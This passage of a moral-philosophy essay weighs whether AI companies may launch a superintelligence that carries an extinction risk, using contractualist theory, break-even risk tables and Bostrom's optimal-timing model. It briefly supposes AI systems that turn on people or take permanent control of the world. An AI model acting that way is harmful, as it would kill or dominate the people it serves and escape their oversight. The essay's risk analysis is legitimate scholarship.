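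But the driver did not make the terrorists, and he acts to save his family from them. An AI company builds and trains the system and chooses when to release it. A closer comparison might be a laboratory that engineers a virus to spread from person to person and make everyone immune to cancer. Its scientists think there is a 4% chance that the virus will mutate and kill everyone. If the laboratory released the virus and it did kill everyone, we would not say that the laboratory had merely enabled the virus to kill. The virus would have copied itself and changed in ways that nobody chose, but the laboratory would have released it knowing that this could happen.

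The companies' best answer is that a virus makes no choices, whereas a superintelligence could refuse to kill, and its makers would have tried to train it to refuse. Responsibility might then pass from the makers to the system, as it passes from parents to a grown child, though nobody knows whether an AI system can be responsible for its actions. Parents also do not usually believe that the child they are raising has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The virus seems the better comparison, at least for a company that sells the system as its product and takes credit for the system's useful work.

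If a company waits, disease and accidents will kill people whom its system might have saved, but the company will only have allowed those deaths. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that distinctions like the one between killing and allowing to die are not important, in the right way, to the potential victims. A woman dying of cancer is no better off for being killed by a disease rather than by a company. If constraints exist for the sake of the people they protect, it is strange that they protect her less than someone the company would kill.

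It is hard to give up the distinction between killing and letting die, though. If letting people die were as strictly forbidden as killing them, a rescuer with one rope would be forbidden to throw it to two drowning people, because he would be letting a third drown. The woman with cancer can reasonably ask a company to help her, but it is much less clear that she can ask it to risk killing her neighbours to do so, even if they might also benefit.

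The distinction does less to justify a government ban on the work. A company that stops only withholds its own help, but a government that bans the work prevents a rescue by someone else, like a man who blocks an ambulance. Still, the police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd. Whether a ban can be justified in the same way depends on how dangerous the system is.

These considerations don't settle an exact weight, but trolley cases suggest a rough one. Lazar and Graham think you may turn a trolley onto one person to save five, but probably not onto two. This implies that a death you cause by turning a trolley counts for more than two and a half deaths that you allow, but no more than five. However, turning a trolley redirects an existing threat, and deontologists are usually stricter about starting a new one. A superintelligence would be a new threat, which is a reason to use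 a weight above five, and ten is a fairly modest choice.

### Launching now or waiting five years

Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence now, with some chance of killing all eight billion people alive, or wait five years and launch it without that risk. Suppose also that a safe launch would immediately prevent all deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during the delay.

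If deaths caused and deaths allowed count equally, launching breaks even at a 3.9% chance of catastrophe, because 3.9% of eight billion is about 310 million. If a death that the company causes counts as much as ten that it allows, the break-even chance falls to 0.39%.

| Weight of a death caused | Why someone might choose it | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the number of deaths matters | 3.9% |
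| 5 | The most that the trolley cases suggest | 0.78% |
| 10 | A new threat is worse than a redirected one | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | The constraint gives way at a thousand lives | 0.0039%, or about one in 26,000 |

Many people in the field give estimates above all of these figures. The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, and Amodei's lowest figure was 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. According to Torres, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. These estimates are not about this particular launch, but anyone who thought it carried a 5% risk should prefer to wait, even if they don't believe in constraints. The constraint makes a difference to someone like Aaronson, who would accept 2%. At that level, a launch would kill 160 million people on average and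 save 310 million, so it would be justified if all deaths count equally, but not if causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent two.

The assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths at once is very generous to the company. The system would have to cure ageing, cancer and heart disease on its first day, and people would have to make the treatments and deliver them worldwide that same day. The system would also have to stop every war, murder and car crash. If it prevented only a tenth of the deaths over the five years, the break-even risk would be 0.39% with equal weights and 0.039% with a weight of ten. It would be lower still if researchers used the five years to find some of the cures by safer means.

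Lives that the system only might save could also count for less than their expected number would imply. In the last study by Ryazanov and colleagues, participants considered an action that would certainly kill some people but protect others from a missile. When the missile was certain to hit the others, 84% supported the action, but support fell to 40% when it had only a 1% chance of hitting a group a hundred times as large, although the expected number of lives saved was the same. Disease differs from the second case because many sick people are sure to die without help, but nobody can be sure that superintelligence would help them.

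*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even someone who cared only about the sick and dying should choose other ways to help them. Its suggestions include preserving patients' brains in the hope that future doctors could revive them. This alternative is weak because nobody has ever been revived this way. The argument is stronger if the alternatives include ordinary medical research.

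The calculation favors delay by assuming that five years would remove the whole risk. If all deaths count equally, each year of waiting must lower the risk by about 0.78 percentage points to break even, so a fifty-year delay would have to lower it by about 39 points. On that view, a company should launch now if five years would cut the risk only from 10% to 7%, because waiting would on average lose more lives than it saved. With a weight of ten, waiting would still be clearly better. A company that waited while its rivals went ahead might remove very little of the risk and still give up the benefits.

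The sum also counts all deaths equally, whatever the victim's age, and leaves out how many years each person might gain from a successful launch.

Counting future people would make launching look far worse. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could yet live on Earth. If preventing their lives were as bad as killing them, the equal-weight break-even risk would fall to about one in 32 million. But a ban on killing doesn't protect people who will never exist, because an AI system cannot kill them. Their absence could be a terrible loss without making the constraint any stronger. Häggström now thinks arguments about distant generations are an impractical detour, since people alive today have enough reason to object.

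## Justifying a risk to each person: ex ante and ex post contractualism

When a company weighs 160 million expected deaths against 310 million expected rescues, the sum is the same whoever the 160 million are. Contractualists think it should matter who they are, because a justification has to work for each person separately. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave this view its best-known form in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, where he argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

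Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes two rules that make this test strict. Under the individualist restriction, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, so many people's small objections cannot be added together, and nobody may object on behalf of the general good. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So a contractualist compares the strongest individual objection to each option and picks the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

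Scanlon's example is Jones, a technician trapped against live wires in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can stop his agony only by cutting the broadcast for several minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Someone who adds up outcomes has to leave Jones there if the audience is big enough. A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and his is always greater. Numbers can still matter when complaints are equal. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities essay about where donors should give, explains Scanlon's reasoning. If you could save either one person or two others from death and saved only the one, the second of the two could complain that you had acted as if she weren't there.

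The test also covers people who cannot speak for themselves, because Scanlon asks what reasons anyone in a certain position would have. A baby threatened by an AI catastrophe has the same reason to object as an adult. This was less clear when the complaint was about domination.

### Planes over Jeb's farm

Risk makes the test ambiguous, because a person's complaint can look very different before and after an accident. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates this with air travel. Parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people on the ground. Suppose, for simplicity, that the people who fly and the people who live under the flight paths are separate groups. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly injured by debris in his lifetime, as do ten million other people like him. One day, a piece of a plane takes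 off his left arm while he is tilling his field.

Ex ante contractualists measure complaints before anyone knows the outcome and discount the harm by its probability. Jeb can then complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, and a traveller who could never fly again has a stronger complaint against a ban. Flying is therefore permissible on views of this type, which Aaron James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend.

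Ex post contractualists look at the outcome they expect. With ten million people at risk, they should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is 99.995% if the risks are independent. They cannot yet identify a victim, but they can be almost certain that there will be one. Sophia Reibetanz argues that such a person should have a complaint "based on the full magnitude of the harm". No traveller's convenience outweighs the loss of an arm, so on this view it seems that nobody may fly. Korbinian Rüger also favours an ex post approach, with amendments.

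Reibetanz supports her view with the case of an unexploded mine. A hundred labourers are about to till a field, and the mine will seriously injure exactly one of them. Only you can find and remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so on the ex ante view each complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine where it is. That seems wrong, and it is hard to see why learning the victim's name should affect whether you must remove the mine.

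Ashford objects that the ex post view would forbid far too much. This is the paralysis problem again, but only for risks spread over so many people that someone is almost certain to be harmed. Endörfer thinks that ex post contractualists can permit more than their critics suppose, partly by requiring compensation. Without some such addition, the ex post view gives the injury to Jeb's arm more weight than everyone's holidays.

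### A million children

Frick's main case for the ex ante view concerns a virus that will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes three vaccines, only one of which can be produced.

| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
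| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | Saves 999,000 children but cannot help 1,000 whose names and genes are known | Certain death | Death |

Ex ante contractualists rank Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1, because with either of the others some child would have a complaint about death.

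Frick asks us to think about one child at a time. Suppose Ann is the only patient. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, and it is strange to say that the doctor wrongs one of them by doing what is best for each. That child would seem to have a complaint merely because there are 999,999 others, since she would have had none as the only patient.

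This argument is attractive, but it doesn't limit the risk much. With these scores, Ann should accept any chance of death below 20% to save her leg. If the chance were 19%, a doctor who gave a million children Vaccine 2 would expect 190,000 to die. The scores are only illustrative, and most parents would probably put a life with one paralysed leg much closer to 10. Still, an ex ante contractualist who thinks 19% is too much has to say that the gamble is bad for Ann, because the number of deaths cannot count against it.

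Scanlon worried instead that a rule under which hospitals chose a few people at random for painful experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand, because most people would gain from the research and few would be chosen. Frick answers with the decomposition test, which requires each voluntary act in a policy with several stages to be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. The experiments fail this test because nobody could justify them to someone already chosen for them. The test also applies to a company that develops AI over many years. Even if its plan was a good gamble for everyone at the start, each later release must be justifiable to everyone given what the company has learned by then.

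### When the victim has no name

Rüger thinks the ex ante view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victims will be. Suppose a laboratory tests all the children and finds that Vaccine 3 will fail for 1,000 of them, but its computer then loses the list. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of having been on it, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine it forbade before the list was lost, even though the same children would die in either case.

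He gives a more violent example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is made of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either the person in the weak box, who will die, or at the other 25, whom the breaking glass will disfigure but not kill. Disfigurement reduces their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist will say you should save her, since her life matters far more to her than an unscarred face does to any of the others. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting the weak box gives each of them an expected wellbeing of about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives them about 9.52. So the ex ante view implies that if you cannot see who is in the weak box, you should let that person die.

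Frick could reply that people can act only on what they know. He considers a vaccine for which an expensive test could identify the children it will not help, and thinks that doctors may use it without the test if the limits on what they can spend to find out are justifiable. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, replies that contractualism is about what people could justify, not what they actually justify. Since contractualists already consider objections that nobody will ever make, he sees no reason to ignore a complaint just because we don't know whose it is.

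The problem of names largely disappears for extinction, since either everyone is a victim or nobody is. It is still uncertain whether the system is dangerous, and Frick's condition about reasonable spending is useful here. A company shouldn't be able to weaken everyone's complaints by declining to run a test. With eight billion lives at stake, it should spend an enormous amount on finding out whether the system is dangerous before it uses its own ignorance to justify the risk.

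### Luck and genes

Steuwer's own view is meant to keep the advantages of the ex ante approach without making it matter whether a victim can be named. He imagines that a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. In one, Bob Johnson in Florida would lose his leg. The other would release dust over forty million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but Steuwer says that this person can object to certain death, so Bob must lose his leg.

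In another version, a roulette wheel replaces the dust and will drop a ball on one Californian at random. Steuwer assumes that the wheel is truly indeterministic, so before the spin there is no fact about who will die. Each Californian can object only to a one-in-forty-million chance of death, which is a smaller complaint than Bob's. So the government may spin the wheel, although it knows that someone will die. Steuwer calls the wheel's victim luckless and the dust's victim doomed. We can tell a luckless victim that she had an excellent chance of surviving, but a doomed victim never had any chance.

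Steuwer supports the distinction with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an air base in the Second World War where pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have sent half of them, chosen by lot, on one-way flights with heavier bombs and less fuel, and kept the rest behind. That would have doubled everyone's chance of survival before the draw, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was because it would have sent some pilots to certain death.

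It is unclear which kind of risk AI poses. If present training methods reliably produce systems that turn on people once they are powerful enough, a launch dooms everyone, and the apparent 10% chance only reflects our ignorance. In the dust case, though, we know that somebody has the fatal gene. Here the launch dooms either everyone or nobody, and we cannot say that it would certainly kill anyone. So even someone who accepts Steuwer's distinction would have to use the best available estimate of the danger.

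### Suikkanen's middle view

Suikkanen starts from the ex post view but adds a complaint about having been put at risk, which people keep even if the risk turns into harm. Someone killed in a game of Russian roulette can therefore object both to his death and to the risk. Contractualism allows one person to combine several complaints, but not different people to combine theirs.

Suikkanen applies this to the vaccines. Under Vaccine 1, each child can complain about a paralysed leg and about living under a principle that made this certain. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the total complaint against Vaccine 1 can be greater, and the doctor may choose Vaccine 2, as Frick wants.

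The difficulty is that those complaints would have to be implausibly strong. On Rüger's scale, a paralysed leg counts as 2 points of harm and death as 10. If the seriousness of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, a point of risk would have to count for more than four times as much as a point of actual harm for Vaccine 2 to come out ahead. It is hard to believe that children should mind the prospect of a paralysed leg four times as much as the paralysis itself. A drunk driver's near miss surely gives the pedestrian a smaller complaint than a collision would.

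The addition makes better sense when nobody is harmed. If a company launches a superintelligence and nothing bad happens, an ex post view based only on actual injuries would give nobody grounds for complaint. Suikkanen can say that the company imposed a serious risk on each of eight billion people, which is what premise 2 of the argument against building superintelligence requires.

### Eight thousand deaths, spread out or all at once

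Suppose two activities each expose all eight billion people on Earth to a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the first, as with flying, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. The second is a gamble that will either kill everybody or do no harm. Both cause 8,000 deaths on average.

| | Independent risks | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | One in a million | One in a million |
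| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | One in a million |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | A one-in-a-million chance of death | A one-in-a-million chance of death |
| Strongest ex post complaint | Death | A one-in-a-million chance of death |

Ex ante contractualists treat the two activities alike, but ex post contractualists do not. Ex post contractualists refused to discount a death because somebody would almost certainly suffer it, whereas a gamble on extinction will probably kill nobody. They could refuse to discount any harm, however unlikely, but then they would have to forbid even lighting a gas stove. If they do discount unlikely harms, their objection to gambling with all of humanity is much weaker than their objection to an activity that kills 8,000 people a year, or even one.

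Endörfer's account of when a harm is foreseeable obscures the difference between independent and correlated risks. He suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and takes this to mean that at least one victim is nearly certain. But if each person's risk is exactly 1/*n*, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63% when the risks are independent, and just 1/*n* when they are perfectly correlated. If eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk, they are far above his threshold, but if the risk is perfectly correlated, it is not foreseeable that anyone will die.

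Steuwer uses a similar comparison against the ex post view. Besides the roulette wheel, he imagines guns in the sky, each aimed at one Californian and each with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two die, and an 8% chance that at least three die. He also imagines a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing all forty million people. The wheel, the guns and the gas all kill one person on average. An ex post contractualist might want to treat them alike, since a death is no less bad for the victim when others die too. But only the wheel is certain to kill someone, so only the wheel gives anyone an undiscounted complaint. To make the gas as objectionable as the wheel, she would have to add up forty million tiny complaints, and then she could hardly refuse to add up the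 annoyance of the viewers who want Jones to wait.

He also shows that the ex post view's verdicts depend oddly on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat it with a chemical that has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person. Treating the whole state's water would more likely than not kill someone, while treating the water of Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents, would have just over a 1% chance of doing so. An ex post contractualist may have to forbid the governor to treat the water but allow every county to do it, although the same people would face the same risks.

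### Is the gamble really easier to justify?

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) accepts that contractualists should treat independent and correlated risks differently. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a country's risk of an AI catastrophe, from one in a million to five in ten million. The country has one hundred million people, so the research would save fifty lives on average.

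If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that he was letting them die because he expected to save more people. But the catastrophe will kill either one hundred million people or nobody, so no outcome of the research involves fifty deaths, and Arthur is almost certain that helping the patients will not lead to anyone else's death. Curran concludes that both ex ante and ex post contractualists should tell him to treat the patients. She argues that averages do not matter in themselves and are useful only when they indicate what to expect.

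That is a reasonable thing to tell ten dying patients, but a donor who declines to reduce a danger is in a different position from a company that creates one. The security research would remove a tiny part of an existing risk, whereas a company that decides not to launch is certain to avoid all the risk its launch would have imposed. Nothing in Arthur's case suggests that he may impose a one-in-a-million chance of death on a hundred million people to raise money for the patients.

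The ex post view's ranking of flying as harder to justify than the extinction gamble is still hard to accept, and would be even if extinction were more likely. Suppose that a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person then loses one point on average on Rüger's scale, while Jeb loses two if losing an arm is as bad as having a paralysed leg. So on the ex post view, people have a stronger complaint against an airline that will certainly cost one farmer an arm than against a company that has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive. This is a more serious problem for the view than Ashford's objection, which showed only that it is too strict. The ex ante view ranks the two cases sensibly, because the launch is far more dangerous to any given person than an aeroplane overhead.

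But on the ex ante view, each person also has an equally strong complaint whether an act has a 10% chance of killing one stranger or a 10% chance of killing eight billion people. If a benefit to one person is large enough to justify the risk to that person, then giving eight billion people the same risk and the same benefit is no harder to justify. Most people think it is harder to justify, even if all eight billion would take the gamble, because the end of humanity seems worse than a very large number of separate deaths.

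Some of this extra badness can count as a personal complaint. People care about what happens to their children and their work after they die, and a catastrophe that kills them would destroy those too. On the other hand, nobody would be left to grieve, whereas independent risks leave behind parents who have lost a child. The rest of the extra badness would have to come from outside contractualism, because the loss of music or of human history is not any particular person's complaint. Frick thinks justifiability to each person is only one of the things that make acts right or wrong, and a contractualist who accepts this can count the loss of humanity separately.

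Contractualists can strengthen the objection because Scanlon's test applies to principles that everyone could adopt, not to single acts. A principle that let a company take a one-in-a-million gamble with everyone's lives would let others do the same. If a thousand companies and governments did so every year, and the gambles were independent, a person would face about a 7% risk of being killed over seventy years. People could reasonably reject such a principle. So contractualists can explain what is wrong with a small extinction risk more easily than threshold theorists, who struggle to say when separate risks should be added up.

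Another option, which Curran discusses, is Alex Voorhoeve's view that lesser complaints can be combined against a greater one if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Curran tests for relevance by considering what a person may refuse to sacrifice. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He must cross, although a car might kill him, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a nearly certain one. Curran concludes that the hundred million complaints in Arthur's case cannot be added together.

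The same test gives a different answer for the risks that some AI developers have described. If crossing the road carried a 10% chance of death, most people would think that Harry could stay where he was. So complaints against a 10% risk pass the test, and on Voorhoeve's view eight billion of them might combine into an overwhelming objection. The limit lies somewhere between one in a million and 10%, which is vague, but unlike a bare probability threshold it has a rationale, because it depends on how much risk a person must bear to save someone else. Sick people whom the system might cure would also have complaints that pass, so the test would not automatically settle the matter against the company.

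### Volcanoes and AI companies

Curran worries that her argument proves too much. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either make the city safe or save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives on average, but because the risk is correlated, contractualists of both kinds seem committed to saving Donald, which hardly anyone would want a government to do.

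She answers that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention even if they cannot justify each project. Floods and earthquakes are common enough that a country which prepares for many of them will almost certainly save somebody. She admits that this has awkward results. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worth having, but a strict contractualist could not treat a complaint discounted by 30% as equal to Donald's. A useless project could also become justified just by being added to a programme that was already saving lives.

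She doubts that the answer extends to efforts to protect the far future, because each makes so little difference that we would need an impractical number of them to expect any success. Stopping a dangerous launch seems closer to protecting a city from earthquakes, where engineers know how to make buildings safer and are unsure only whether an earthquake will come. Similarly, a government that stops a launch can be confident that the launch will not cause a catastrophe, even if it does not know whether it would have. If rival companies would launch similar systems, the government would have to stop them too, and its chance of success would depend on enforcement.

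If a government may justify its projects together as a programme, a company that plans a long series of releases should have to justify to each person both the whole series and each release when it comes.

### People who are not yet born

The argument so far has not relied on future generations, whose numbers usually dominate arguments about extinction. Contractualists find it hard to accommodate future people. Rethink Priorities notes that any particular possible person has only an infinitesimal chance of ever existing, so on the ex ante view that person's claim to our help is infinitesimal too. Since contractualists do not add claims across people, trillions of such claims count for no more than one. The essay concludes that, for a contractualist, money for preventing extinction should generally go to the world's poorest people instead, through charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

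The non-identity problem is a further difficulty. A superintelligence would affect which children are born far more than MacAskill and Mogensen's trip to the supermarket does. If it took permanent control of the world and people went on having children, those children would not have existed without the launch. As long as their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the launch made them worse off. A contractualist could reply that the test concerns positions rather than particular individuals, and that anyone born into a world run by a hostile machine would have reason to object to the principle that allowed it.

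Curran accepts that future people can have the same kinds of complaint as living people, but argues that these complaints are usually weak because we can rarely do much to change the far future. However, she is discussing interventions that slightly improve people's prospects, and she assumes for simplicity that the number of future people is fixed. Her argument therefore does not settle the case of a launch with a 10% chance of leaving no future people.

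Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a more generous view, arguing that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and so have at least some rights now. This could help people who will be born whatever the companies do, including those who would grow up under an AI's control. It is less clear that his view could give anyone a right to be born, since such a right would let countless possible children complain about contraception, which hardly any contractualist would accept. If extinction comes, everyone already alive and any children born between the launch and the catastrophe will be in a position to object, but the people whom extinction prevents from existing never will.

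## Whether the gamble on superintelligence is in everyone's interest

Ex ante contractualists judge a risk by asking whether it is a good bet for each person who bears it. A patient may sensibly accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation that could give her decades of extra life. If launching a superintelligence were a bet like that for every person alive, nobody would have a strong complaint, however many people a catastrophe would kill.

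Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the best case that the gamble is in everyone's interest. His argument surprised many readers, because he helped make extinction from AI a serious subject and has usually stressed the huge number of people who could live in the future. In this paper he counts only people alive now.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom thinks critics of the AI companies are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas those who go without superintelligence will die anyway, most within a few decades. He compares us instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The surgery might kill her, but if it works she will gain many healthy years. Whether she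 should have it, and when, depends on how much risk she can tolerate and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine makes everyone young again and keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97%.

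The result doesn't depend entirely on such long lives. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, still above Amodei's 10–25%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The limit also varies little from person to person. On the 1,400-year assumption, a newborn with 75 years left gains from any launch with a risk below 94.6%, and for someone with ten years left the limit is 99.3%. So if the only alternative were never to launch, and Bostrom were right about the benefits, an ex ante contractualist would find hardly anyone with a good complaint about a 10% risk. Bostrom has since said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this calculation, which leaves out a great deal and only shows when life expectancy rises.

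Bostrom's calculation leaves out how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, he says that *x* could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch kills. The same arithmetic would then favour releasing a gas that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom has replied that such a lottery leaves people very unequal, and that killing people may differ from allowing a technology to progress. The first reply is odd, since killing the other 3% would restore equality without helping anyone. The second relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which counts against a company that launches the system itself.

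### How long to wait

A heart patient can postpone an operation, and we could likewise launch superintelligence later and more safely. Contractualists compare an option with every alternative, including delay. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy in some of his cases.

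| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its current level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| By 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest optimal delays occur when research speed is moderate and the starting risk is high. Even if the risk is 95%, launching immediately is optimal in the model when research cannot reduce that risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average.

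Many economists give less weight to benefits further in the future. When Bostrom discounts each future year by 3%, most of the value of a very long life disappears. On his formula, the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

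In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down after a year or so. He concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build the system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In one of his cases, the finished system starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the best pause is 1.3 years, after which the risk is still just over 10%.

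These results depend on how quickly people die while they wait, and the death rate in the model is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. For eight billion people, that is 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die in the first ten. With the real rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years, not eight months. Allowing for the aging of today's population would shorten the delay slightly, but it would still be far longer than he suggests.

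Bostrom's more detailed model is less sensitive to this. In one version, the yearly death rate drops to one in 1,400 as soon as the finished system exists. Even then, the best pause for a 20% starting risk is at most 3.3 years if he discounts future years by 3%, and at most 6.3 years if he discounts them by 1.5%. This is partly because he assumes that safety research will progress rapidly and then stall. That may happen, but nobody has ever studied a finished superintelligence, and steadier progress would make a longer wait worthwhile.

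### The young and the old

Even if we use the right average, some people may lose from the gamble. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a launch in ten years has a 5% chance. If we wait, a person's expected years are the years she can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that she is still alive then and the launch goes well. Someone with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate has a 78% chance of living another ten years, so she can expect 9 years before the launch and 1,036 after it. In a rich country, the first person below could be a healthy young adult, the second someone in her early seventies and the third someone in her late eighties.

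| Yearly death rate | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch in ten years | Chance of being dead in ten years, launch now | Chance of being dead in ten years, launch then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,120 | 1,327 | 21% | 6% |
| 2.5% | 1,120 | 1,045 | 21% | 26% |
| 10% | 1,120 | 496 | 21% | 65% |

The gamble is not in everyone's interest compared with waiting. The young woman loses 207 expected years if the company launches now, and the oldest person loses 624 if it waits. Waiting benefits people whose yearly death rate is below about 1.8%, which is the great majority of those alive. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

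Heart surgery doesn't create this conflict, because an old patient can have the operation while a young one waits. If superintelligence is built, the old and the young face the risk at the same time.

Contractualists choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest, rather than counting how many people each option favors. If we measure complaints in expected years, the old woman's complaint about waiting is three times as strong as the young woman's complaint about launching now. A compromise would do better still. If the risk falls steadily from 20% to 5% over the ten years, it will be about 15% after two years. Launching then would leave the young woman 139 years short of what she could expect from the ten-year wait, and the old woman 146 years short of what she could expect from an immediate launch. Any other date within the ten years would leave one of them with a stronger complaint.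 So ex ante contractualism could recommend that a company wait two years and then take a 15% chance of killing everyone.

This treats the two women's complaints as alike, but the old woman is asking to be saved, while the young woman is asking the company not to kill her. If causing a death is worse than allowing one, the case for waiting is stronger.

It is also unclear whether the wait is available. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. Computers might keep improving, so that progress was explosive when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might make governments more totalitarian. He is less worried about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart.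 If a ten-year pause were likely to end with a careless rival launching at a 20% risk, the young woman would lose much of her reason to prefer it. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but weaker reasons to launch now, since a company that cites them still has to show that nothing safer is achievable.

### Who is worse off

Many people think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours a faster launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose if the gamble fails and more to gain if it succeeds. People who are old or very sick also cannot wait for better odds.

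It is less obvious who counts as worse off when the good is life itself. Priority goes to the old if the worse off are people with few years left, and to the young if they are people who have lived only a short time. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the child a stronger claim just because she has lived for less time. Bostrom prefers to compare whole lives. He thinks people now around 80 in rich countries may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from future medicine, so this comparison also favours developing superintelligence sooner.

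But he compares the lives people would have without superintelligence, whereas a contractualist also has to ask how people could fare under each option. If a launch kills everyone, a 20-year-old will have lived for 20 years. If the company waits and the old woman dies in the meantime, she will have lived for nearly 90. Measured by whole lives, the 20-year-old therefore faces the worst possible outcome. The 20-year-old's complaint still has to be discounted by the probability of that outcome, but it starts from a much greater loss.

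One could go further and say that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits that it would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that another century matters as much to a 90-year-old as reaching 30 matters to a 20-year-old.

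### Attitudes to risk

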